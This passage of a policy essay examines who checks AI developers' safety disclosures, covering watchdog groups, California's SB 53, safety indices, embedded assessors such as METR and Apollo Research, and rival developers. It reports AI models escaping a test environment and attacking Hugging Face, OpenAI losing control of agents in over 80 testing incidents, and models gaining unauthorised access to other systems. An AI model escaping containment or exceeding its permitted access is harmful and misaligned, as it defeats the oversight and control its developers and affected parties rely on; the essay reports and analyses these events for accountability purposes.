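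Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Stein-Perlman had found it ambiguous soon after the framework came out. AI Lab Watch wrote that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" require misalignment safeguards, and added in a footnote that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy. This supports OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear. It also means an outsider had publicly described the problem about ten months before the company mentioned it.

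Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies, supplemented by the judgment of its internal experts. The evidence in the system card is mixed. In simulated networks the model kept up complex attacks through many steps, and US government testers saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, given that an earlier, less advanced model already led public rankings for working unaided.

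OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of the model inside the company would not have been adequate for a safeguards report, because it reviewed activity only after it happened. OpenAI would therefore have had trouble showing that it complied with the framework as the Midas Project reads it. Under OpenAI's own reading, whether it complied depends on how much autonomy the model had, which an outside reader could not determine from the system card.

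A log would have recorded the dates of the framework and the approval, but wouldn't have settled which reading was right. A stated threshold, like the 50% in the invented entry for Example-4, would have left less to argue about.

### What a reader can do under SB 53

Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), a law firm's briefing, says the law takes effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make misleading statements about whether they comply. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

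The developer still writes the framework. Johnston told Nolan that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and change it when necessary. OpenAI could have amended the disputed sentence before the release. Instead, it explained in the system card what it had meant, and nobody has yet settled whether that is enough.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Private parties can't sue a developer for violating its framework, although employees can sue if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger. A reader can write to the attorney general but cannot compel an answer. Certificate authorities, by contrast, must answer a complaint within a day.

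The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The office was pursuing another AI company, xAI, at the time. In Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta described plans for an AI accountability program and said his office had moved quickly against xAI over sexual images its chatbot made of real people. The Midas Project could point only to a missing safeguard, not to identifiable victims like those in the xAI case.

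### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to California, roughly 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The attack harmed Hugging Face directly, which put it in a position somewhat like that of a bank whose name appears on a forged certificate. But it found the intruders in its own systems, without the help of a published record.

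In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Johnston said that on a plain reading of the framework, the models had reached Critical, the highest danger level. Calvin thought it looked that way too, and asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

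These models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't show that the earlier model had long-range autonomy. It does make the disputed safeguard look important, because OpenAI had written that passage about models that could get past its test environments and monitoring. OpenAI has since begun monitoring for misalignment whenever its Astra model is used as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and staff can interrupt risky activity. The attack is a more likely cause of that change than the Midas Project's complaint.

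The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily. In August the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It had opposed the bill's predecessor and had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it.

At the end of September, Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. In announcing this, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November the office sued. The title page of its case, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites the state's laws on unfair competition and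 public nuisance, and doesn't cite SB 53. (A breach of another law can support an unfair-competition claim, so SB 53 could still come into the case.)

The suit gives a rare measure of how much public disclosures had left out. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the complaint is accurate, someone who read everything OpenAI published would have learned of about a third of the incidents.

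Investigators with subpoenas had trouble getting the rest. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state had accused OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by supplying little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

Four nonprofits have also gone to court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out their case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They chose a law that private parties can use, but it is no substitute for the right to sue polluters under the Clean Water Act:

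| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general and some other public lawyers; private parties who have lost money or property |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $2,500, in suits by public lawyers |
| What private parties can win | Nothing for a broken framework | Court orders and the return of money or property |

Someone who merely reads a system card and finds a false statement hasn't lost money or property. The nonprofits will probably have to explain what the developers' conduct cost them before a court considers whether it was unlawful.

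### What criticism cost the critics

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of a lawsuit with Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to become a for-profit company. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, cites an NBC News count of at least seven such nonprofits.

The demands were broad. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that a sheriff served Calvin with a subpoena at home. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also asked who funded Encode and whether Encode had any contact with Musk. Johnston said his subpoena covered all the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

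Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was preserving evidence for the Musk case. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He also described delivery by a sheriff as standard procedure. Both groups denied receiving money from Musk, and Johnston said OpenAI could simply have asked. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended the company's right to take part in debates over regulation but wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

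A company in a lawsuit can legitimately ask whether its opponent is paying its critics, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed a small group's conversations with every journalist. The subpoenas made it harder to criticise OpenAI, whatever their motive. Johnston told More Perfect Union, the media organisation that was Landymore's source, that OpenAI wanted every document his group, the Midas Project, had about the restructuring. He had earlier said that news coverage of the subpoena led insurance brokers to refuse to cover the group, though the insurers' own explanation is not public. He suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidating it.

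The inspection game shows how such risks affect reading. Suppose, as before, that reading an entry costs $20,000 and a catch is worth $100,000 to the reader. If publishing a criticism also carries a one-in-ten chance of a $100,000 legal bill, and the reader expects to publish something about every entry, the average cost rises to $30,000. The violation rate at which reading becomes worthwhile then goes from 20% to 30%. (These figures are invented too.)

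OpenAI's subpoenas concerned its restructuring and the critics' lobbying, not anyone's reading of a system card. The Midas Project still made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex four months later. But a group with one full-time employee can't easily keep reading disclosures while answering a large company's legal demands. That burden may also have discouraged other people from starting, and there would be no record of them.

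### Academics who grade the companies

Universities have more staff than the Midas Project and are harder to intimidate. Their best-known effort to read developers' disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University. It scores companies out of 100 on whether they disclose facts such as where their training data came from and how people use their models.

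For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched public documents for the answers. In May 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which shifted some of the work onto the companies and produced information that had not been public. The average score rose from 37 to 58 between those two editions, then fell to about 41 in the December 2025 edition, although the companies and questions changed between editions.

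The academics did repeat the index, despite the incentive to publish something new instead. But 19 months passed between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and several companies released more than one generation of models in that time. The index measures disclosure, so a company could earn a point by describing a poor practice. The researchers also might not notice if a company described a good practice that it didn't follow.

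The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks experts to judge the practices themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers, several of them professors, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They relied mostly on public documents, but also used a survey the institute sent to the companies.

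Multiplying the number of companies by the number of indicators gives 333 questions. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, which is a guess, reading for one edition would take about 56 hours, and seven reviewers would need almost 400 between them. A shared summary of the evidence could save much of that time. A log would have to attract this kind of effort repeatedly.

The institute has managed that so far. It published further editions in July and December 2025, and Fortune (2025) covered the December one. Because the institute runs the index as part of its campaigning, it doesn't need a journal to judge each edition original. But even a twice-yearly index goes out of date quickly. Reviewers finished scoring for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) in early July, too soon to consider Grok 4, which xAI released that month.

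Anthropic came first in July 2026 with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached certain danger thresholds. Zhu had found a similar trend by comparing versions of the frameworks line by line, which makes the reviewers' conclusion more convincing.

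Some evidence suggests that companies pay attention. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. Five of the nine companies completed it, whereas he recalled little or no interest at the beginning. Tegmark is not a neutral judge of his own index, and answering a survey is much easier than changing a safety practice. The Summer 2025 edition did give companies specific, fairly easy ways to improve. For example, the institute advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done.

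The index had less effect on the companies with the worst grades. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and three of those four failed. Some of the gap in grades may reflect missing answers, since reviewers can't give credit for a safeguard that nobody has described. Mistral told Axios that the method penalised companies that release their models' weights, and argued that outsiders can scrutinise such models directly. Several reviewers were already known to worry about advanced AI, so a company that dislikes its grade can say that the institute chose judges who already agreed with it.

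### Reporters and missing reports

Journalists can reach a far larger audience than any index, and they can get replies. Nolan obtained responses from OpenAI and the attorney general's office, neither of which had to answer the Midas Project. But she was reporting on an alleged violation that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already found. *Fortune* then had to describe a dispute over the wording of one table, and later changed its headline and moved OpenAI's denial higher in the story to make clear that the company rejected the claim.

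Missing reports are simpler to write about. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results, and in the meantime outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested the model at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that year with no system card. Both companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports for all significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* discusses both cases and notes, in Google's possible defense, that the promise didn't clearly require a report on the day of release.

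Transformer doesn't credit anyone with noticing these gaps first. A reporter could have noticed them without a tip, because a model's launch is major news in the technology press and anyone who looks for a report can see that it's missing. Overdue trial results are easy to spot for the same reason. Judging whether a model's safety report is accurate is much harder, and reporters will usually need someone to point them to the problem.

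Xinhua took the figure of more than 80 incidents from the state's complaint, and the state got it from OpenAI. Reporting can also lead to legal action. The opening pages of Platkin LLP's complaint cite the *New York Times*, the BBC and ABC News for examples of AI agents getting into other people's systems.

Advertising and subscriptions pay for much of this reporting, so editors need stories that readers want, and a company publishing an adequate safety report is not such a story. Some specialist outlets have other backers. Transformer disclosed that its primary funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also heavily funds AI safety research. Such a grant can support reporting on dull documents, but it makes the outlet depend on one donor with strong views on the subject.

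### Readings that never become public

All these examples come from published readings. A reporter who spends two days on a system card and finds nothing wrong will write about something else, and a watchdog group is unlikely to announce that a company kept its promises. The public record therefore includes many of the readings that found a problem but few of those that found none.

This makes it impossible to tell how well outside reading works. Suppose one group reads five system cards and exposes one violation, while another reads fifty and also exposes one. Newspaper coverage would look the same for both, although the first group found ten times as many violations per document. The coverage also wouldn't show how many violations both groups missed. Studies of exposed corporate frauds have the same gap. The count that California obtained from OpenAI helps fill it for AI, but it covers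 only one company and one kind of incident.

Readings that end in uncertainty are probably common too, though they aren't very newsworthy. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who couldn't tell from OpenAI's biology tests whether its o1-preview model was "high risk" by the company's own definition, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes a similar problem with protections against misuse. Some companies' measures seemed adequate if they were switched on, but an outsider couldn't confirm that they always were.

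Scorecards have less of this problem because they cover every company on a list and publish the good marks with the bad. Outsiders who read a log would need to keep similar records to show how often they read it and how often they found nothing.

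## Safety institutes, embedded assessors and rival developers as readers

The Midas Project could not establish how much autonomy GPT-5.3-Codex had, because OpenAI hadn't published enough for outsiders to tell. Some other readers are better placed to judge. Government institutes test models before release, a few outside evaluators now have staff inside the developers' offices, and rival developers run similar tests on their own models. Whether they would keep reading a public log depends on their job, who can stop them publishing, and what they can do about a false entry.

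### Governments

Britain's AI Security Institute studies dangerous AI abilities and tests new models. In 2025 its website listed funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Developers give it access voluntarily. It is not a regulator and can't demand documents or fine anyone.

The institute's time with a model can be short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with so little time will probably test the model rather than check whether the developer followed its own approval procedure. The institute publishes results, including those of a joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart in 2024, but it withholds sensitive details. It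 also needs developers' goodwill to see their next models, which gives it a reason to word criticism gently.

The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department and is much smaller. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for 2026. In September 2025 it published a detailed, unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could do this without DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the models.

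The government is less open about its tests of American models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* had already noted that they weren't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any official compares a developer's test results with the developer's own safety framework.

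The US government can act quickly when it wants to. Lawfare reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

Of these three governments, only the European Union clearly employs people to read compliance records. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice send the office their safety frameworks and reports on their models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, though many of them work on other things, such as promoting the use of AI.

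The office's powers grew on 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, the Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

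Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can lodge a complaint against its developer. A member of the public who found a contradiction in a log could also write to the office, but would have no comparable formal role. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so the official with the most access to a developer's records can publish only part of what they contain.

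On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing. According to Axios, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, whereas Anthropic's didn't technically escape, because the company had accidentally given them internet access. The Commission therefore seems to be responding to the disclosures, not to something its staff found in a routine review of files. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the law's research exemption covered such testing. If they are right, the office could read about the tests that went wrong but couldn't punish anyone for them.

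### The access Anthropic gave METR

An institute that tests a finished model can't see how the developer behaved while building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A log that listed only approvals of finished models would also miss such incidents.

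In September 2026, leaders of the main AI companies promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions.

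Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The article also says that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the removals publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

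The terms of an earlier review were tighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked the review altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and the three researchers changed none of their conclusions.

### How METR checked the August report

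Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages. One section dealt with the danger that AI would speed up AI research, and with it the arrival of models that nobody knows how to control. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions:

1. The company observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
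2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI doing the research, and not to extra computing power or other inputs.

The public report put the effect of AI on Anthropic's research below a factor of two. METR could compare this with the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an account of the differences:

| Source | Estimate of the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Public report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
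| Private report | Just below 2, and more likely too high than too low; but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was consistent with its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

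METR also made its own estimate, which took much longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

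The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated how fast that score grew before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

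These figures are quite consistent with Anthropic having been right in August, because the interval covers values well below two and the conclusion about AI's share was partly a judgment. The comparison between the public and private texts is stronger evidence that the report understated the acceleration, because it didn't require anyone to determine the true rate.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. According to Cotra, the company had already said in a filing earlier that month that it might meet the threshold imminently, so METR's review may not have caused the change.

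### What a reader of the public text could have found

Several outsiders read the August report promptly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered it for investors on the day of release and repeated the statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. A day later, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, and that models had become too capable for its best tests. The blogger also noticed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

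The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also went through the report and objected, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report described the situation on 15 July, which he thought was quite a while ago given the pace of change. He pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of the report but hadn't.

Careful public readers could therefore have suspected that Anthropic was near its threshold, but they could not have known that the private text described exceeding it as plausible, or calculated the 1.97 figure. Public benchmark scores would have been a poor substitute. Brinsa explains that METR found it especially useful to know when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, because some models are used inside the company for months and never released to the public.

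METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, and its objections divide in a similar way. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. One objection was that the argument overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. Anyone with enough expertise might have noticed that from the public text. Another was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which a reader would struggle to spot without the individual answers.

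METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists other private material METR had for the same review: a draft of an internal review, Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report.

A log entry could close some of this gap by giving the number. In August, "below threshold" would have been accurate and a log verifier would have found nothing wrong with it, but "1.97, threshold 2" would have made any reader curious. Anthropic would still have chosen which indicator to enter.

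### Redactions and the second reader

The public saw METR's conclusion but little of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The assessment had begun two months before Anthropic's October announcement, and its terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories described in the announcement.

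Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a dangerous technique for speeding up research in a safety review would defeat the purpose of the review. But Anthropic, which wrote the report, also decided which evidence against it the public could see. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it was free to state its overall conclusions about risk. AP (2026) reported METR's main finding the same day, so the warning reached people who would never read either document.

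METR's readers still have to trust METR on the redacted points. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that more than one outside group read the nearly complete text and comment on whether each removal was reasonable. It also warns that embedding outsiders could lead staff to share less with one another if they expect awkward information to end up in a public report.

Cotra's post shows that a second reader can draw a stronger conclusion than the original reviewer from a partly redacted review. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. She relied on the published text and Anthropic's framework, and would have had far less information two months earlier. She concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold, while METR had judged this only plausible.

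Such reviews are expensive. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 27 person-weeks, which at an invented cost of $5,000 per person-week comes to nearly $140,000. That is seven times the $20,000 assumed earlier for reading an entry. A reader paid $100,000 for each violation would never find such a review worthwhile. Reviewing all twelve developers in Zhu's study this way once a year would take about seven full-time staff and cover only one kind of danger.

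### OpenAI's agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to his company as well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that month on the principles OpenAI wanted assessors to follow, which included giving it time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the details of their work:

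| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, then two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
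| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, then a public report |

METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the company's systems for monitoring its models.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually full terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides any request for more access. It can also ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that exists only inside the company, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

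The ban on reporting about internal models matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and unreleased. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests failed on such a model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI covers what people say in conversation. Apollo Research can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo Research's right to explain its own limits as essential to the agreement.

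Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought conversations with staff were important because they reveal what an outsider has missed. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

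OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. That may well happen, since Transluce and OpenAI already intend a fuller assessment in early 2027. For now, an employee who knew that a logged result was wrong would have to tell an assessor with the company's knowledge or find another route.

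### Who pays the assessors, and who can dismiss them

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Transluce is also taking no fee from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Forgoing fees avoids the usual worry about auditors who depend on their clients, but it means the assessors need other funding for salaries.

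Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, works on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture could supply far more readers than a nonprofit, but it makes its money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a scathing review of a leading developer might hurt its own business. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

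*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. It ranks audits in four levels by how much they rely on trusting the developer. Current practice reaches only the lowest level. Only the highest could rule out serious deception by the developer, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, so it partly reflects what assessors would like for themselves.

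An assessor that refuses a fee can still lack independence in other ways. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

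After Gyges wrote in September, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a question that mattered to investors during a stock-market filing. This disagreement counts against the idea that METR's friendships keep it quiet, but it doesn't answer the point about authority. Anthropic compared METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, yet a bank can't remove those examiners the way Anthropic could remove METR.

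Apollo Research accepts part of the criticism. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The published terms do not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to delay a model because an assessor objects.

### Rival developers

A rival developer already employs people who understand safety tests, so it doesn't need a grant to hire them. They know which results look too good and which shortcuts are tempting. The rival may also gain customers when a competitor gets into trouble, much as a politician gains from exposing an opponent's mistake.

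In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results in August. As VentureBeat reported, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than one of its own Claude models. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, which reduced errors but made the models less useful. Anthropic argued that developers benefit from comparing notes because no single team can think of every useful test.

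In the exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each criticized the other's models, and neither simply declared itself the winner. But both companies had agreed to take part, and they tested how the models behaved, not whether their developers had kept accurate records. OpenAI's testers were no better able than anyone else to check an Anthropic approval.

Shortly before the results came out, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its models for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. A rival wouldn't need such permission to read a public log, but might need it to check an entry by testing the model.

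Staff at rival developers have also criticised a company for not publishing a report. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety documentation, Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working at OpenAI, called the company's approach to safety irresponsible. He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. A researcher at Anthropic called the release reckless. xAI published a system card in August, but journalists and campaigners had complained too, so its publication can't be attributed to the rivals' criticism alone.

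Both men wrote personal posts on social media. Their employers made no formal complaint, and OpenAI was in a weak position to make one because it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier. A developer that criticizes a competitor's records can expect the competitor to examine the developer's records in return.

Suppose, using invented figures, that exposing a rival's violation would bring a developer $5 million in new business, but that the rival would respond by searching the developer's own entries, and a violation found there would cost the developer $20 million. Exposing the rival is profitable only if the chance of such a discovery is below 25%. A developer that puts the chance at 5% expects to lose $1 million from the search, so it still expects a net gain of $4 million. One that puts it at 40% expects to lose $8 million, so it doesn't report the violation. Developers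 with clean records would therefore do most of the reporting, and two careless developers would have good reason not to report each other.

Competitors may also prefer weak standards for everyone. If a company complained that 300 questions were too few for a rival's biology test and a regulator agreed, it would have to write more questions for its own test too.

Certificate authorities have faced the same choice for longer. Sectigo's dispute with DigiCert shows that they sometimes criticise one another and can receive a lawyer's letter for it, but the published incident counts don't show how often they report a competitor. The rewards for reporting one are probably greater than in AI, where a developer that breaks its safety framework usually keeps its customers. When browsers stop trusting a certificate authority, all its customers have to buy certificates elsewhere. Symantec's business,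 for example, went to DigiCert.

Antitrust law adds another risk when rivals act together. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

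A company that reads a rival's entries and publishes its objections on its own makes no agreement with anyone, so the suit shouldn't deter it. The risk would be greater if developers divided the log between them or agreed on which violations justified holding back a model. Dividing the log would solve the volunteer's dilemma, but the companies' lawyers would probably advise against it until a regulator had approved the terms.

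## Tests of automated checkers as readers

A rival developer may stay quiet about a competitor's entries to protect its own, and most other readers run short of staff or money. Software costs little to run, and it checks the thousandth harmless entry as thoroughly as the first. The FDAAA TrialsTracker already finds overdue trial results this way, but an AI log would raise harder questions. Take the invented entry for Example-4, which scored 38% on a test with a threshold of 50%:

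- **Completeness:** does the entry say which test the developer ran, on which version of the model, and who approved the release?
- **Consistency:** do the test, threshold and safeguards match the developer's own safety framework?
- **Truth:** did the model really score 38%, and was that the only time the developer ran the test?

A program that reads only the log and the published framework can check the log for completeness and consistency, but it can't establish that the entries are true, because a false entry can have every field filled in and satisfy every rule.

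### Format checks on certificates

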